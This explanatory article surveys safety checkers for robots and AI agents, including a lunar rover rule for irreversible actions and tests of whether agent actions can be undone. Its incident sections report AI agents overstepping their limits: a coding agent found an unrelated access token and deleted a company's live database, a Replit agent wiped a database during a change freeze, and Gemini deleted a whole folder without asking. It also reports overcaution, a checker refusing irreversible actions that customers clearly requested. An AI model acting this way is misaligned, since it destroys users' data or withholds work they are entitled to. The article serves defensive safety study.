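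All these failures were avoidable, because the team accepted a task only after an ordinary planning program had used the danger conditions to find a safe plan for it. A designer who has the conditions can therefore reject every dangerous plan or have a planning program write a safe one. The hard part is getting the conditions right. Another language model wrote them for DESPITE, drawing on injury records, household tasks and a database of social norms. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks, especially those based on social norms.

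A checker that rejects a plan can also help improve the next one. In *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026), a simulated robot had to carry milk from a counter to a table. After each failure, a program estimated which part of the plan, such as where the robot stood, had contributed most to the failure and corrected it for the next attempt. This reduced failed attempts by 10% when the planner was good and by 37% when it was poor, compared with drawing a new plan at random.

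### Guess only when a mistake can be undone

DESPITE's checker knows every relevant fact, but a real robot's inventory may be wrong and its sensors may not have looked yet. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, propose a rule for this situation and test it on a simulated rover that maintains a base at the Moon's south pole. Their checker treats each fact as true, false or undecided. It changes these entries only after a measurement, so neither the inventory nor anything the language model writes can alter them. It then applies a different standard to each kind of action:

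- a reversible action may run unless the checker knows that one of its preconditions is false;
- an irreversible action may run only if the checker knows that all its preconditions are true.

If an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the rover first makes whichever set of measurements can settle them in time using the fewest resources. A wrong guess about a reversible action only wastes time, as when the rover drives to a shelf and finds it empty. After one wrong guess about a fact, the rover has to measure that fact before relying on it again.

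An action counts as irreversible if the rover cannot get back to the earlier state with its reversible actions. The two irreversible operations are handing over cargo, because it locks into place at its destination, and removing a module from a unit that has power, because this permanently damages the connector. Removing the module therefore needs approval from Earth.

Suppose a power unit has shut down because a module inside it has failed. The only spare is unusable, but a neighbouring unit, which has power, contains a working module. The language model proposes this plan:

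| Step | Kind of action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the failed unit | reversible | run; the unit shuts down again after 3 seconds |
| Take out the failed module | reversible, since this unit has no power | run |
| Take the working module from the other unit | irreversible; approval undecided | wait and ask Earth |
| Install it and reset the failed unit | reversible | run once the rover has the module |

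A reply from Earth takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover has to ask by 616.5 seconds. If it asks at 500 seconds, the answer arrives at 808.5, and the rover either removes the module or stops with it still in place. In one simulated run, the language model didn't propose the request until 723.5 seconds. The reply would have come too late, so the checker ended the mission at 723.6 seconds.

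Huang and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that no irreversible action starts with a false precondition, however bad the planner or the inventory, provided that conclusive measurements are correct and actions have no effects beyond those in the model of the rover.

According to the second, every policy that waits for verified preconditions must spend at least a certain amount of time establishing them. The rule achieves this minimum unless an ordinary action could settle a fact faster than a sensor could.

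The third concerns how a mission ends. It assumes that the planner always finds a valid plan when one exists, that actions succeed with some positive probability, and that the task stays solvable. Under these assumptions, the mission ends with probability 1, either with a verified goal or with a "certified hold", a stop at which the checker can identify an irreversible action that no equally careful policy could still carry out.

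In 21,000 simulated missions with correct observations, the rule never allowed a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible action with a false precondition. This held even in missions where every record was wrong or every plan with an irreversible action had been sabotaged. A rule that acted on assumptions for both reversible and irreversible actions allowed a hazardous action in about 7% to 8% of missions at every rate of sabotage.

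The team then introduced sensor errors. The simulated rover took no hazardous actions in 5,000 missions with up to 2% of observations wrong. It took hazardous actions in 2 of 1,000 missions with 5% wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 with 10% wrong. Its own sensors were wrong 0.72% of the time. The safety margin may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the trials drew each error independently, whereas a shadow at the lunar pole could cause errors in several cameras at once.

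A language model planned another 58 missions in a more detailed simulation. It proposed irreversible actions with undecided preconditions 19 times, and the team inserted four more such proposals. The checker held back all 23. The rule that acted on assumptions let 21 such actions run in 36 missions, and eight of them were hazardous. In six of the eight, the rover delivered cargo to an occupied stand, and the cargo fell to the ground.

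A checker can also be too strict. A rule that required verified preconditions for every action was as safe as the new rule, but its median mission took 1.50 times as long as the fastest one, compared with 1.10 times under the new rule. The stricter rule could also leave the rover stuck. The rover needed an empty gripper to read a label, but it could not put down what it was holding until it had verified that the shelf was free.

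The theorem about hazardous actions covers only operations the designer has marked as irreversible. Picking up and placing objects counted as reversible, but the rover dropped an item in 10 of 196 attempts. It could not pick anything up from the ground, and five missions under the new rule failed because an item had ended up there.

### Safe states for software

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a command to delete a file or send an email. A useful safe state for such an agent is one from which somebody can put things back as they were. Stopping is not enough, as it might be for a vehicle with its brakes on, because the agent may already have deleted the only copy of a file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring the earlier state: a complete record of that state must exist, the person or agent responsible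 must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

A deleted file can meet all three requirements if a copy survives. An email meets them only until the agent sends it. A payment usually fails the third, because the recipient may already have acted on it. A refund can compensate for the payment, perhaps minus a fee, but does not restore the earlier state.

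Snapshots (saved copies of a system's state) work best for private files, but they can undo too much. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file also erased changes that a colleague had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept changes to separate paragraphs but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that restoring files without restoring the programs that use them leaves the two inconsistent.

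Restoring a snapshot also cannot undo effects outside the computer. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server. Restoring the agent's files does not cancel the rental, so the recovery program has to send a separate command. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how restoring the agent's own memory can cause harm by erasing the record of an outside action without undoing its effect. The agent may then repeat a payment it has already made.

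A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. It can't undo an action, and it helps only if the preview covers everything the real action would touch. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi warn that it can call functions that do more than read. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a similar problem with junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. Because of them, a deletion can reach files well outside the folder where it starts.

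Confirmations also can't undo an action, but they let a person stop a mistake before it happens. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents hold back when they shouldn't act, includes a task in which the instruction changes from archiving one file to deleting an entire documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made. In another test, a transfer of $5 million failed only because the account held too little money. A benchmark that counted only completed transfers would have recorded that run as harmless.

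*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests for actions that go beyond what the user authorized, and its categories of harm include privacy breaches, financial losses and data loss that is hard to reverse. Its runs last at most five minutes, so it cannot detect failures that develop over days.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In one of the best-documented real cases, dated 24 April 2026 by the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a test version of the system when its login details failed. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway,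 the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups also appeared to be gone, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. People were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

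Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the agent had sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. A checker given only the name of the action could not have distinguished a deletion through the website from one through the interface. Another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface now had the same delay.

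The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A similar safeguard had failed in July 2025, when, according to Fortune (2025), a Replit agent wiped a database during a declared freeze on changes. An instruction is only part of the model's input, whereas a shield can block a destructive command whatever the model proposes.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version. This reply is weak evidence of what caused the action, but the lunar rule would not accept a guess in place of a proven precondition. To apply that rule, someone would have had to mark the deletion as irreversible and require proof that the volume held no live data. The check would also have had to run on Railway's side, or at least inspect every command, because a checker that looked only at the agent's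 approved list of tools could have missed a request sent directly to the interface.

### Looking for an undo before acting

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a checker that tests whether each action that changes something can be undone before allowing it. A person first writes down which actions undo which others, and how completely. The checker then looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one, scores each step from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.8 or if there is no way to undo it, which scores 0. If cancelling a booking recovers 90% of its value, for example, the booking could score 0.9 and go ahead.

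This is close to a safety proof, but Kang and colleagues caution that the sequence may not work in practice, since the checker does not simulate the state the action would produce. They tested the checker with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They measured task reward, which does not directly show how much harm the checker prevented. Average reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, while gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks.

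One likely reason is that customers often want things that cannot be undone. The lunar rule lets an irreversible action run once the rover has verified its preconditions. A similar rule could treat a customer's clear request as a precondition, but the version of POLAR in these tests refused irreversible actions regardless of any such request.

### Does an incomplete list help?

The main objection to all these checkers is that nobody can write a complete predicate for an open-ended environment. A lunar base has a fixed set of equipment, but a software agent may encounter tools, files and people that its designer never considered. The effect of a tool can also depend on the agent's earlier actions. Fetching a web page is normally harmless, but an agent that has just read a private document could leak the document's contents in the URL it requests.

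Waghmare and Sufi's attempt to classify tools supports this objection. They sorted 536 tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects are irreversible. When Sufi later reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original ones, and 67 were more cautious. They also tested a supposedly reversible action, making a commit in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, and found that the documented way to undo it did not fully restore the earlier state if the commit had completed a merge.

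Marking a few irreversible actions can already prevent some of the worst mistakes. The lunar study is good evidence for this, since marking just two operations eliminated every hazardous action of those kinds when the sensors were accurate. The evidence for software is weaker. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs, some of which contained attacks, and counted where their checker would have asked for approval. In all 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the checker would have asked before that action. A simpler checker that distinguished only between reading and writing would have caught 18. Theirs would have caught the other 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks.

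The better checker added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs, but the total was still 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. Someone asked to approve that many routine actions may stop reading the requests. The replay also cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their checker reduces harm in real use.

The usefulness of an incomplete list depends on how the checker handles unlisted actions. If it lets them run, any omission could lead to disaster. Waghmare and Sufi's checker instead treats an unrecognised action as irreversible and asks for approval. It works like a safety predicate, which returns only "safe" or "unknown". A missing entry then leads only to a request for approval, and the designer can add harmless actions to the list over time. A wrong entry is still dangerous, as the Git example suggests, so each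 entry needs testing before the checker relies on it.
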